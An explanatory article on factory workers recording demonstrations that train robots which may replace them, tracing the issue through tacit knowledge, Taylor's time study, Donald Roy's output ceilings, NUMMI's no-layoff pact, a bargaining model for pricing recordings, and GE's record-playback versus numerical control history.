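# Factory workers training the robots that may replace them

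## Why machines have had to learn factory work from workers

Many factory robots now learn new tasks from demonstrations. A person performs the task while instruments record it, and software uses the recording to control a machine. The person may guide a robot arm by hand, steer it remotely, or do the usual job wearing a head-mounted camera. In India, thousands of factory workers wear body-mounted cameras for this purpose, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026). The people recorded often hold the jobs that the robots may later take over, so the practice raises questions of pay, consent and collective bargaining.

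A study that the carmaker BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics published in November 2026 illustrates what a demonstration involves. A robot has to pick foam strut covers out of a bin and set them in a narrow row, yellow side down. The foam can bend as the gripper lifts it, so a cover that leaves the bin straight may reach its slot crooked. To teach the job, an operator spends hours guiding the robot through the motions again and again while cameras film the scene and software logs each movement. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) reports that the robot completed the last stage of the task in 45% of trials after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two and 95% after eight. The human effort was greater than those hours suggest, because the software had already learned from other film of industrial work. The project gathered nearly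 296 hours of recordings in all.

### Skill that nobody can write down

An engineer who programs a conventional robot specifies where the gripper should go and when. This works for a weld on a car body that stops in the same place every time, but it works badly when the right movement depends on how the material behaves at that moment, because the person who does the job well usually cannot state the rule. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, called this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square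 of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

Feeding two layers of cloth under a needle takes the same sort of skill. On an ordinary sewing machine, small teeth below the cloth pull the lower layer forward while the presser foot, which holds the cloth down, drags on the upper one. Layers that start level can therefore end up uneven at the end of the seam. A tailor prevents this by holding the lower layer back slightly with the fingertips. How hard to hold it differs between slippery lining and denim, and changes as the machine speeds up. A tailor would probably show a trainee how hard to hold the cloth rather than give a number.

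Robot builders face the same difficulty. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, general manager of the Chinese sewing-robot company Aitu, compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. Aitu says its robots succeed in 97% of attempts to separate pieces of fabric, but only for one product category and one type of fabric. That is still about thirty failures in every thousand attempts, and a robot that has learned one material may struggle with the next. Ordinary video also shows force only indirectly, so some people who collect training data add sensors. Xinhua's *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (2026) describes a cobbler in Hebei who repairs shoes while wearing gear that records movement, touch and how hard he presses.

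Some tacit knowledge is more about diagnosing problems than about manual skill. *숙련공의 손길 AI로 데이터화… 명장의 '감(感)' 다 살렸어* (김, 2026) describes how master workers in South Korean press shops respond to a tiny dent in a part. Before they call the part defective, they consider the wear on the die, the way the metal sat in it and the faint sound of the machine's vibration to trace the cause. A head camera would film the dent and might pick up the sound, but it would not record which of the two the master was attending to.

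South Korea also shows why manufacturers feel some urgency. It has about 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, yet painting, polishing, welding and inspection still depend on experienced people, as 한 (2026) reported in *숙련공 떠나는 제조현장…피지컬 AI로 '노하우' 보존한다*. The share of manufacturing workers aged 60 or over rose from 5.4% in 2010 to 17.5% in 2025. When a polisher retires, the skill may be lost, which gives the employer a reason to record it that has little to do with cutting staff. The workforce is aging, but this argument also suits companies with something to sell. The same article covers the purchase of a firm that turns skilled workers' movements into robot paths. A recording that preserves a retiring polisher's skill may also let the employer avoid hiring another polisher.

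A human usually still has to show the robot the job, even when AI helps with the training, according to Ciupek (2026) in *Data Factories*.

### Taylor's stopwatch and the planning office

Employers wanted workers' knowledge long before they could put it into a robot. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, began timing workers at the Midvale steelworks in Philadelphia in the early 1880s and built a theory of management on the results. *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) set out the theory for a general audience. Taylor started by admitting that management lacked a large part of the traditional know-how that was the "principal asset or possession of every tradesman". In a works with 500 or 1,000 men in twenty or thirty trades, he wrote, even the foremen, most of whom had been first-class workers themselves, knew less than the men under them did collectively.

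Workers also withheld some of this knowledge deliberately. According to Taylor, employers had in mind a maximum daily wage for each class of worker, so anyone who showed that a job could be done faster could expect to do more work for little or no extra pay. Economists now call this loss of incentive the ratchet effect. The men therefore worked slowly on purpose, which Americans called "soldiering", and older workers taught younger ones to do the same. Their silence had a different cause from the one Polanyi described, because they could have told their employer how fast the job could be done but chose not to.

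Taylor used time study to find the best way to do a job. An observer picked ten or fifteen men who were especially good at the job, preferably from different firms, and broke the work down into elementary motions. The observer timed each motion with a stopwatch, cut the slow and useless ones, and combined the quickest of the rest, with the best tools, into one sequence. Taylor held that a trade might have forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing each act, and that one of them was always best. The chosen sequence became the standard, and each worker got a written instruction card setting out what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

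Taylor openly wanted management to take over "much of the work which is now left to the men". In his 1903 paper *Shop Management*, he wrote more bluntly that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and concentrated in a planning department. Knowledge that tradesmen had held in their habits would move to an office, where engineers and clerks would keep it as rules and standard times. In return, by Taylor's estimate, workers would earn 30 to 100 per cent more. He added that the men under the system had never gone on strike. That stopped being true within a year, when moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out in August 1911 after an observer timed one of them with a stopwatch.

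The instruction card could list the order of the motions and the seconds for each, but leave out the grip because its reader already had hands and some experience. A robot has neither, so it needs more than the card provided. A recorded demonstration can supply part of what is missing, even if workers can't or won't explain what they do, because they only have to do the job normally. They still have some power, since they can do the job badly or take the camera off.

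### Three uses for one recording

A camera pointed at a worker's hands can serve three purposes that people often confuse, partly because the equipment looks the same.

An employer or data firm may record workers to program a robot. The robot either repeats a recorded movement exactly or, in imitation learning, uses software that works out what to do in a given situation from many recorded examples. The recordings need to show hands and objects in close detail, and it helps to record many workers doing the job in slightly different ways, but it doesn't matter who the workers are. If the robot eventually works, people across the whole trade may lose their jobs, years later and perhaps in another country.

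Measuring a worker on film requires a name or number to identify the person and a clock to time the work. The results are standard times, rankings and counts of idle minutes, which can affect the worker as soon as the next target is set or the next wages are paid.

A recording can also train other people, and it does this best when it shows a clean performance, slow enough to follow, with some explanation. Workers have always taught newcomers, and this use is often harmless, but a worker with a rare skill can lose some bargaining power once others can learn that skill from a film.

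Film has long served more than one of these purposes. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, American contemporaries of Taylor, began filming factory workers around 1912 with a clock in the picture, so an analyst could time very small movements. They also taught trainees with films and with wire models of the path a skilled hand took.

A head camera in 2026 can be used to measure workers' output, train other workers and train machines. At Pearl Apparel, a garment maker outside Delhi, the teams who handed out the cameras spoke of "Output and time calculation". Human resources staff told the tailors that the footage was for "training other workers in the future". The tailors told their manager it was for AI, according to The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back*. The human resources staff were guessing, because senior management had not told them the purpose, though the footage could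 have been used that way. The other two explanations match what the data firm, Egolab.AI, was offering. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* found that the firm promised factory owners reports on their workers' efficiency in return for footage, which it packaged for robotics companies. Because the firm gets access to factories by offering these reports, measuring workers and collecting data for robots go together.

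Workers who consent to one use of a recording have not consented to every other use. For example, a tailor who would happily film a lesson for apprentices has not agreed to let the footage be used to rank workers or train a robot.

### What a robot can do to the demand for labour

When a machine takes over part of a job, it affects demand for labour in two opposing ways, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have made central to the study of automation. The displacement effect lowers demand because the machine does tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand because cheaper production increases output and creates other work, in the same factory or elsewhere in the economy.

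Suppose a garment factory employs 100 people, and robots that load cloth remove a fifth of the labour in each shirt. The factory then needs only 80 people to make the same number of shirts. To keep all 100, it must sell 25% more shirts, and whether it can depends on how far the price falls and how many more shirts people then buy. If the robots cost almost as much as the workers they replace, they displace as many people as cheaper robots would but barely lower the price, so their productivity effect is weak.

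Taylor argued that workers were wrong to fear for their jobs, relying on what is now called the productivity effect. He said machinery had made shoes so cheap that working people bought one or two pairs a year instead of perhaps one pair every five years, and that the shoe industry employed relatively more men than ever. He gave no employment figures. Even if the claim is right, it concerns a trade in which many customers had been going barefoot, and demand can grow that much only once. It also covers jobs in the industry as a whole, and a hand shoemaker who lost a living to the machines gained little when a factory in another town hired machine operators.

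Chinese robot developers now make similar arguments. In Xinhua's article on factory humanoids, Lou said that far more garment workers retire or leave the industry each year than robots replace, and Xiong Rong, a robotics professor, expected new jobs in maintenance and debugging. Both have a stake in the robots' success, but Lou's claim can be checked. If it is true, displacement may show up as unfilled vacancies, with few dismissals.

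### Questions to ask of each case

The cases run from American machinists in the 1940s to Korean car workers in 2026, and the same few questions make them comparable.

The request for workers' knowledge may come from the employer, an outside data firm or a government, and its source usually indicates who will own the result. 이데일리's *산업 명장의 현장 노하우, AI에 담는다* (2026) reported that the South Korean government is funding AI models of master craftsmen's know-how.

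What were the workers told about the purpose, and what did they receive in return? They may receive their ordinary wage, a separate fee, or a promise about future jobs, which protects them only to the extent that they can enforce it.

In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear head cameras. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes one of them, a grocer who owns the shop. A shopkeeper can turn down the offer and open as usual the next morning. But a factory worker answers to a supervisor, and may be able to refuse safely only if the whole line refuses, or if a union or a law protects the refusal.

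What happened to jobs is a separate question from whether the factory adopted the robot, because a recording may never lead to a working robot, and jobs can disappear for reasons unrelated to robots. For the newest recordings, it is too early to answer either question. Lou expects garment factories to test robots on single processes from 2026 to 2028, and to begin using them across several tasks at scale only after that.

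## When workers hide their shortcuts and when they share them

Workers who find a faster way to do a job can share it with their employer or hide it, and their choice depends largely on how they expect the employer to respond. In a Chicago machine shop in the 1940s, operators hid what they knew because they expected a pay cut. At a car plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, workers had a contract that limited layoffs, and teams wrote down the best way to do each job. Workers whose employers ask them to wear cameras today face much the same choice.

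### The $1.25 ceiling

Donald Roy, a sociology student at the University of Chicago, took a job drilling metal parts in 1944 to pay for his studies. He stayed for eleven months, told neither managers nor workmates that he was studying them, and wrote up his shifts from memory at the end of each day. His 1952 article, later published in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), includes a log of his hours and earnings.

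Methods Department staff timed each job in the shop and then set a price per piece. An operator whose pieces came to less than 85 cents an hour got 85 cents anyway. Earning at least that much from the pieces alone was called "making out".

Between 9 November 1944 and 30 August 1945, Roy worked 1,850.5 hours, of which 1,350.9 were piecework. He made out in 669.4 of the piecework hours, almost exactly half. His hourly earnings formed two clusters, whereas most would probably have fallen near a middling figure if they had depended only on how hard each job was. When he made out, he earned between $1.25 and $1.29 an hour 64% of the time. When he did not, he most often earned between 35 and 54 cents an hour. He earned more than $1.34 an hour for only an hour and a half.

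The operators created the upper cluster by limiting their own output. Before Roy had drilled anything, a senior operator, Jack Starkey, warned him that if Starkey turned in $1.50 worth of pump bodies an hour, the Methods Department would come down the next day, retime the job and halve the price. Starkey would then be working for 85 cents. He also told Roy about two operators on one machine who had raced each other up to $1.65 an hour. The firm halved the price, and the two had to keep a job nobody else would take. Joe Mucha, who ran Roy's machine on the day shift, watched Roy's totals and warned him not to go over the limit.

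To illustrate the ratchet effect, suppose a job pays 10 cents a piece and an operator makes 100 pieces a day, earning $10. The operator finds a shortcut, makes 150 and earns $15. The employer notices and cuts the price to about 6.7 cents, so that 150 pieces earn $10 again. The operator earned more for a few days but must now make 50% more pieces for the old wage. A colleague who never learned the shortcut and still makes 100 now earns only $6.67 a day. But an operator who keeps the shortcut secret can make the usual 100 pieces in two-thirds of an eight-hour shift and has two hours and forty minutes to spare.

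Roy's spare time grew in much this way as his skill improved. From March to August, on jobs that reached the ceiling, he was idle for an average of 1.39 hours of each eight-hour day. In July and August the average was about two hours. On 27 June he did three and a half hours of productive work. Operators also kept a private stock of finished parts to turn in on a slower day. When Roy tried working as fast as he could, he found twenty jobs that could have paid more than $1.30 an hour, and he estimated that he would have averaged $2.01 on them without the ceiling. On those jobs, the ceiling meant that he earned 76 cents an hour less and the firm lost more than a third of his working time.

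The operators were most careful when the Methods Department was about to set a price. Al McCann, who was then setting up the machines, started Roy on one of these jobs at a low speed and told him to stay there until someone raised it. The man at the next machine thought even that was too fast. On a batch of gear parts, Roy followed their advice and made 64 in a day. The next day the job had a price, $7.95 per hundred, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours. He had expected to struggle to reach 100, so he had also misjudged how much he was holding back.

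Workers can hide their best speed from a stopwatch by working slowly. This is less useful against a camera recording demonstrations for a robot, because the film still shows the movements, and the robot can later perform them faster. To hide a method, a worker has to use a different one while the camera is recording.

Holding back could also push a price up. For months, the operators on Starkey's machine made only two or three hinge bases an hour, at 23 cents each, while Starkey argued for a higher price. The firm raised the price to 28 cents and then 31. McCann, by then one of those operators, said each piece took exactly sixteen minutes. A few weeks later he gave up hope of another rise, turned the machine speed up from 95 to 130, and made 31 pieces in a day. Soon he was finishing in six hours and worrying that the price would come down again.

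The operators kept to a ceiling and constantly talked about price cuts, but Roy pointed out that this talk did not prove that fear of a cut caused the ceiling. To test that, someone would have to reduce the fear and see whether output rose. Elton Mayo, the best-known industrial psychologist of the period, had blamed such ceilings on workers' failure to understand management's economic reasoning. Roy doubted this, since the men around him calculated their earnings all day. Fear of a cut cannot explain the lower cluster. On badly priced jobs, operators saw no point in straining to reach the 85 cents they would receive anyway.

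Wartime conditions may have mattered too. Jean-Pierre Briand and Jean-Michel Chapoulie note in their introduction to the French translation that workers could not easily leave their jobs and that the unions had agreed not to strike, which left working slowly as one of the few ways to apply pressure.

Michael Burawoy, also a sociologist from Chicago, took a job in the same shop in 1974, which by then belonged to the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers. He recounts in *Manufacturing Consent* that the operators were still making out, and that they limited the output they reported to 140% of the standard rate. They quarrelled less with management than Roy's workmates had, and more with the people who brought them stock and tools. Burawoy came to see making out as a game. Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues (2019), in *Back to the Shop Floor*, summarise the argument that workers who played it were tacitly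 consenting to its rules, including management's right to set the rates. On this reading, hiding a shortcut was a settled part of factory life that posed little threat to the employer. But it reduced the firm's output, and the operators had not given it up after thirty years.

### Why a promise is hard to keep

An employer who wants workers to share their shortcuts could promise not to cut the piece rate, but it is hard to get workers to believe this. In *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, Carmichael and Macleod (2000) concluded from an economic model that in a competitive environment, firms inevitably cut piece rates and workers inevitably hide their ideas, but that in some less competitive ones, a firm can use piece rates to win its workers' cooperation.

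A rival firm can make the promise expensive to keep. Suppose one firm goes on paying 10 cents a piece after its workers reveal the shortcut. A competitor that learns the shortcut can teach it to new recruits, pay them 6.7 cents a piece, and still offer the going wage of $10 a day. The first firm now pays 50% more for labour per piece than its competitor, so it has to cut the piece rate or lose business. Workers who see this coming have no reason to believe the promise, even if the manager is sincere. They will reveal a labour-saving method only if they trust that they won't lose by it, for instance because a contract binds the firm or because the firm values its reputation more than the saving. The firm could also pay for the idea up front, as economists later tried in Pakistani football factories.

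Carmichael and Macleod found support in the histories of nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment. Lincoln has long paid by the piece and has a policy of not cutting a rate merely because workers earn a lot on it. Firms can get around such a policy by redesigning the job. Roy quoted John Mills, a former telephone engineer, on the equipment maker Western Electric, which was known for never cutting a piece rate. If a job paid more than the firm thought right for that class of worker, its engineers redesigned it and set a new price. Starkey expected the same in Chicago, where he thought a different drill size would be enough excuse.

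A later experiment seems to contradict Carmichael and Macleod, most likely because the two studies concern different kinds of knowledge. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and that the effect almost disappeared when there was. A quick worker can take that speed to another employer, so the current one must pay for it or lose it. But once a shortcut is known, anyone can use it, so a rival doesn't need to hire the person who found it. A demonstration for a robot is closer to the shortcut, because whoever recorded it keeps the recording after the worker leaves.

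### Standards written by the team

New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, was a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota that built cars at Fremont from 1984 to 2010. It took over a GM factory that had closed in 1982 with more than 700 grievances outstanding and about a quarter of its workers absent on a typical day. Around 85% of the workers NUMMI hired had worked at the GM factory, and the same union, the United Auto Workers, represented them. GM sold most of the cars, and Toyota ran the plant.

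Paul Adler, a business-school professor at the University of Southern California, interviewed managers, workers and union officials at NUMMI from the late 1980s. In *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992), he described a system that kept Frederick Taylor's idea of a single best sequence for each job and expected everyone to follow it to the second. But NUMMI had no industrial engineers to define work methods, whereas the old GM factory had employed 82. Teams of five to seven people and a leader wrote the standards themselves. They had to agree on the standards with the other shift and with the teams before and after them on the line, and there was a set procedure for proposing changes. A worker who found a shortcut was therefore supposed to write it into the standard so that the other shift would use it too.

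NUMMI's 1985 contract gave workers a reason to share their shortcuts. The company agreed not to lay anyone off "unless compelled to do so by severe economic conditions" that threatened its long-term viability. Before any layoff, it had to take steps such as cutting managers' salaries and bringing contractors' work back into the plant. In return, the union accepted that NUMMI would not contribute to a GM scheme under which workers with ten years' service who lost their jobs could receive close to full pay until retirement. Mark Hogan, the senior GM manager at the plant, told Adler that the commitment was crucial, because workers knew that no one would lose their job over a suggestion for improving efficiency.

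Poor sales of the Chevrolet Nova, NUMMI's main product, soon tested the clause. During 1987 management slowed the line from a car every 54 seconds to one every 78. Hogan counted 264 more workers than the plant needed. The company assigned 100 of them to a new model and to improvement projects, and used the other 164 places to rotate the workforce through 128 hours of training each. At the end of the year it slowed the line again, then shut the plant for five days of compulsory holiday. It also asked employees to spend three more days away from production, which they could take as paid holiday or unpaid leave. Some of those who came in did building and maintenance work that contractors would have charged over $100,000 for. In 1988 the plant ran at 58.6% of capacity but laid nobody off.

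The company kept its promise even though it had not broken even by 1991. A small firm in a competitive trade might have gone under, but two of the world's largest carmakers backed NUMMI, and both had reasons to persist. GM wanted to learn Toyota's methods, and Toyota wanted experience with American workers and suppliers, as well as less trade friction with the United States. This fits Carmichael and Macleod's condition fairly well, although NUMMI paid by the hour and had no piece rate to protect.

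Adler reported that within two years of opening, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and that consumers and GM's own auditors put its Nova in the top category for quality. Hogan estimated that the plant was 10 to 20% less automated than a typical GM compact-car plant, so machinery does not explain these results. The manager of the stamping shop, which pressed the body panels, said that it scrapped 0.2% of its output, compared with 3 or 4% at a typical GM plant. Absenteeism averaged 2.5%. More than 70% of workers took part in the suggestion scheme each year, contributing about six suggestions per employee.

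The scheme paid little for labour-saving ideas. According to the stamping manager, a suggestion that saved the work of one person on the line, worth about $50,000 a year to the company, earned around $70. A suggestion that saved the same amount in materials earned about $1,100. Workers in Roy's position would hardly have revealed a shortcut for $70, so job security may have been the main reason workers in this scheme shared theirs.

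It is hard to tell how much the clause mattered, because so much else had changed. Applicants went through a three-day assessment, and most of those hired had already seen the factory close once, in an area where several other large employers had shut. Fear of losing another union-wage job could have kept them at work and cooperative even without the clause. Adler called his conclusions provisional. He relied mainly on interviews, and management reviewed the transcripts he first published, though it asked for no changes.

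Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, writing for the American labour movement in 1988, called the system "management by stress" and objected that participation made the work more intense. When a team found a way to save five seconds, the next version of the standard filled that time with other work. Workers in effect timed themselves and handed over the slack that Roy's workmates had guarded. A later critic, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, described the approach as "revamped and intensified Taylorism".

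Adler conceded much of this. Everyone in the plant agreed that they were working harder than they had under GM. But nobody disputed that workers preferred NUMMI, and even supporters of the union's dissident caucus mostly wanted management to run the system properly, not abandon it. Both accounts can be right. The no-layoff clause protected workers from losing their jobs to their own suggestions, but it didn't stop management from filling the spare seconds in each minute with more work, so hourly workers could still face the ratchet as a faster pace.

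### What a recording should cost

A worker can use similar reasoning to put a price on a demonstration. Suppose a job pays $10,000 a year more than the worker's next best option and would otherwise last another four years, so losing it now would cost the worker $40,000. If the employer asks to record the worker and the recording would add 20 percentage points to the risk of losing the job, the expected loss is 0.2 × $40,000, or $8,000. A worker who gives equal weight to gains and losses should refuse to be recorded for less than that.

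Many people would want more. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people typically weigh losses two to about two and a half times as heavily as gains of the same size, as Pendleton and colleagues note. At those weights, the worker would want $16,000 to $20,000. The worker also has to guess the 20% figure, usually knowing less than the employer about what the robot can do.

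An employer who does not want to pay $8,000 can reduce the risk instead. A guarantee that cuts the added risk from 20% to 2% also cuts the minimum payment to $800, provided the worker believes it. If the worker thinks there is an even chance that the employer will ignore the guarantee, the added risk is 11% and the minimum payment is $4,400. Paying an income to workers who lose their jobs reduces the $40,000 loss instead. The GM scheme did this for long-serving workers, while the union at NUMMI gave up this kind of income protection in exchange for a lower chance of layoffs.

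Unlike in the case so far, one worker's recording usually won't change the outcome, because one tailor's footage is about as useful as another's. Suppose a line has 100 workers and the employer needs recordings from any 30 of them. A worker who refuses while the others agree faces the full 20% risk anyway, because the employer can record 30 other people. The worker may as well accept any sum that covers the nuisance of wearing the camera, say $50. If everyone reasons this way, the employer gets its 30 recordings for $1,500, and the 100 workers together take on an expected loss of $800,000.

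The least a worker should accept is $8,000 multiplied by the chance that this particular recording decides whether the robot gets built, plus something for the nuisance. If that chance is one in a hundred, the minimum is $80 plus the nuisance payment. A master craftsman whose skill nobody else can demonstrate has a chance close to one, and can bargain alone for close to the full $8,000. A hundred signed consent forms are weak evidence of fair payment, because each signature shows only that accepting $50 was better for that worker than refusing alone.

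Refusing together would protect the whole line, but each worker has a small reason to agree to record. If nobody else wears a camera, one recording is useless to the employer, so that worker can take the $50 without harming anyone. The refusal fails if thirty people reason this way, so at least 71 have to refuse. In Roy's shop, a similar agreement lasted because operators who shared a machine also shared its prices, and because they could see each other's totals and complained the next day to anyone who had exceeded the ceiling.

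Simply being able to talk to one another seems to lead workers to hold down their output. In the laboratory experiment *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), participants went back to doing so once they could communicate. On a factory line, a union can make holding back a rule and defend the workers who follow it. It can also bargain over the full $800,000, in money or in guarantees, whereas each worker alone could ask for only $50. If the robot is worth more than $800,000 to the employer, the two sides can make a deal and the recording can go ahead.

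This works only if the group includes most of the people who could supply the recordings. If workers at another factory will make the same footage for $50 each, all 100 workers in the group can refuse and still face the same risk.

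## Recording machinists and spray painters, 1946 to the 1970s

In 1945, the inventor Leif Eric de Neergaard applied to patent a way of recording a machine tool's movements and playing them back. General Electric (GE) began building such a system the next year. Manufacturers soon abandoned this method, called record-playback, for numerical control, in which engineers write the movements as coded instructions. Paint shops still used demonstration, with a painter teaching a Norwegian robot by guiding its arm.

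Most of what is known about record-playback comes from the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011), first published in 1984. Noble interviewed the engineers roughly thirty years after the events and intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement.

### How record-playback worked

A machinist cuts metal by turning handwheels that move the cutter or the part along fixed directions called axes. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at GE's plant in Schenectady, New York, fitted these axes with selsyns, devices that turn the rotation of a shaft into an electrical signal. As an axis moved, the peaks of its signal came earlier or later than those of a steady reference signal. They recorded the signals on four channels of a widened magnetic tape.

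To make the next part, the operator played the tape. The control system compared the recorded signal for each axis with the machine's actual position, and a motor moved the axis until the two agreed. Because the comparison was based on the reference signal, a tape that stretched in warm weather did not spoil the part. In 1947 the engineers demonstrated a system accurate to a thousandth of an inch. It could record the movements of a machine under manual control or of a stylus tracing the outline of a template.

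They could also improve on the original performance by erasing mistakes and cutting the pauses when the operator stopped to measure. They hoped to record slowly and play back fast, but had not managed it by the time of the demonstrations. Peaslee noted that the tape also captured adjustments a machinist made without thinking, such as compensating for a worn tool. It recorded some of the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, but only as movements, so the machine would presumably make the same correction even if the tool was fresh the next time.

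GE's engineers made the recordings themselves, in a laboratory, and the machinists did not hear about them. "We didn't go tell the union about the project", Holmes later recalled. Relations between GE and the union were already bad. In early 1946 the union, whose leaders were mostly machinists and toolmakers, had closed the plant for about two months and won a rise of 18.5 cents an hour. Holmes's manager, Harry Palmer, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and its promoters expected it to let firms hire lower-paid operators. Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, saw the system and based *Player Piano* (1952) on it, a novel in which engineers record a master machinist's movements and then no longer need the machinist.

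De Neergaard took the idea to Gisholt, a machine-tool maker in Madison, Wisconsin. Noble's earlier essay *Social choice in machine design* (1979) dates Gisholt's system to 1946–47, but the book puts de Neergaard's arrival in 1950 and the first prototype two years later. De Neergaard and an assistant, Hans Trechsel, then developed a version called Factrol, which could record without occupying a lathe. A machinist entered distances, speeds and angles on a console of buttons and dials, and small gears simulated the movements to make the tape. This was closer to programming than to demonstration, but it used terms that machinists already knew. Several customers ordered Factrol systems, but Gisholt never delivered one.

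### Writing the path from a drawing

Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who was using a computer to calculate points along a blade's outline. In 1949 he persuaded the US Air Force to pay for a machine that would use such figures to guide its cuts, and he passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT engineers demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

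A programmer started from an engineering drawing, described the part's shape mathematically, and calculated the cutter's path. The centre of a cutter half an inch wide, for example, had to stay a quarter of an inch from the finished edge. The programmer broke the path into hundreds or thousands of short moves, coded each as numbers, and punched the numbers into paper tape.

MIT's machine could cut a part without anyone cutting one by hand first. Each electrical pulse moved an axis by 0.0005 inches. To cut a straight line that went two inches along one axis and one inch along another, the controller sent 4,000 pulses to the first motor and 2,000 to the second, spread evenly over the same period.

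Someone still had to decide how fast to cut and how much metal to remove on each pass. Few of the MIT engineers had machining experience, and they soon found that preparing the tapes was the hardest part of the project. Graduate students prepared the first tapes by hand. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for every new part, while numerical control needed a programmer and, before long, a computer.

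### Did managers choose control over cost?

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control largely because it took decisions away from machinists. A tape written in an office would let management set the pace. One visitor to GE's demonstrations said he wanted the machine to "do what I tell it, not what I do". Earl Troup, who worked on selling GE's research to industry, objected that with record-playback the machinist still controlled the speed, the number of cuts and the output. Bethlehem Steel had complained to GE about operators who finished, say, eight steel rolls a day no matter what, much as Roy's workmates kept to their ceiling.

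Noble's best evidence comes from Ford in the late 1960s, because managers there abandoned the cheaper method. Ralph Kuhn, a tool and die supervisor, spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simple way to write their own numerical control tapes. For three typical parts, their tapes cost a fifth as much as those from Ford's programming office and took a quarter of the time. The shop used Kuhn's method for a year and a half. Then, as contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that its members keep the programming work. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the office's tapes. The test covered only three parts, and the account comes from Kuhn, who felt ignored. But if it is roughly right, Ford paid more to keep union members from doing the programming.

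The rival explanation is that the Air Force paid for numerical control because it needed parts that machinists could not cut by hand, so recording a machinist would not have helped. The military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 the Air Force changed about $100 million of machine-tool orders to numerical control, and it placed more than a hundred of the machines with aircraft manufacturers at public expense. A 1958 article, reprinted in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *VAULT // 1958*, credited aircraft with much of the acceleration in computer control. Supersonic aircraft and missiles had to be strong and light, so their makers wanted to machine whole sections from solid metal instead of riveting or welding pieces together.

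According to Hamilton (1997), a University of Warwick thesis on industrial control technology, four British projects developed numerical controls in the mid-1950s, but the expected market never appeared and the firms gave up. British managers also faced unions, so if managers' wish for control had been enough to sell the machines, some of those projects should have found customers. However, Britain's smaller market may also have hurt them.

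Noble accepts much of this. In his 1979 essay, he concedes that the Air Force's most complex parts were beyond record-playback, and says he emphasised control mainly because other accounts left it out. He also shows that the complexity of the parts did not alone determine which method was used. In 1951 Lockheed wanted a machine to cut aircraft skins along five axes. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, recommended a record-playback machine that would make its tapes by following templates, because he thought it would be cheaper and simpler. But the Air Force had already invested heavily in MIT's approach, and Lockheed's machine was switched to numerical control before regular production began.

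GE's system also had faults. It contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which worried factory managers, and the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronisation. Noble argues, plausibly, that money would have solved such problems, as it did for numerical control, but nobody spent the money.

Other writers have challenged the wider argument. In *Numerical Control* (1991), J. Francis Reintjes, who later directed the MIT laboratory, described the technology's development as engineers' work on a problem in aircraft production. Paul Adler, who studied NUMMI, and Bryan Borys reviewed the research on skills in 1989 and found that numerical control had more often raised than lowered the skill its operators needed. If they are right, some managers failed to get the unskilled workforce they wanted, but the finding does not show that they never wanted it.

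Air Force money is probably the better explanation for why firms developed numerical control in the 1950s. The wish for control better explains a case like Ford's, where the machines were already in place and machinists could write the tapes more cheaply.

### The Lynn dispute

Managers at GE's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, expected numerically controlled lathes to need little skill, so they paid the operators at grade R-17, two grades below operators of conventional lathes, who often made the same parts. The operators replied that somebody had to correct for tool wear and uneven castings while the tape ran, and stop the machine when the program was wrong. Noble puts the chance of an error in a new program at over 90%.

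The operators filed a complaint in December 1963. In October 1964 they discovered that managers were secretly paying two colleagues the higher rate, and they walked out. The strike spread to about 600 people and lasted a week. Workers across the whole plant went on strike in January 1965 and stayed out for 28 days. GE gave in and paid the lathe operators the higher rate.

The machines still performed badly. Managers wanted them under the tape's control 80% of the time, so an operator who stepped in to save a part lowered that figure. Some operators stopped intervening, saying, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers." Scrap and machine downtime rose.

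In 1968 GE tried giving the operators more say. Its Pilot Program started with 21 operators, who ran seven lathes over three shifts without a foreman and received a 10% bonus. They helped correct tapes, repair fixtures and inspect parts, and from 1970 they also scheduled the work. The company wanted to learn how to get more from the machines. The union wanted a permanent higher rate and hoped to extend the programme across the plant, but it was also wary, because GE was abolishing piecework at the same time and seemed to be offering the programme as consolation.

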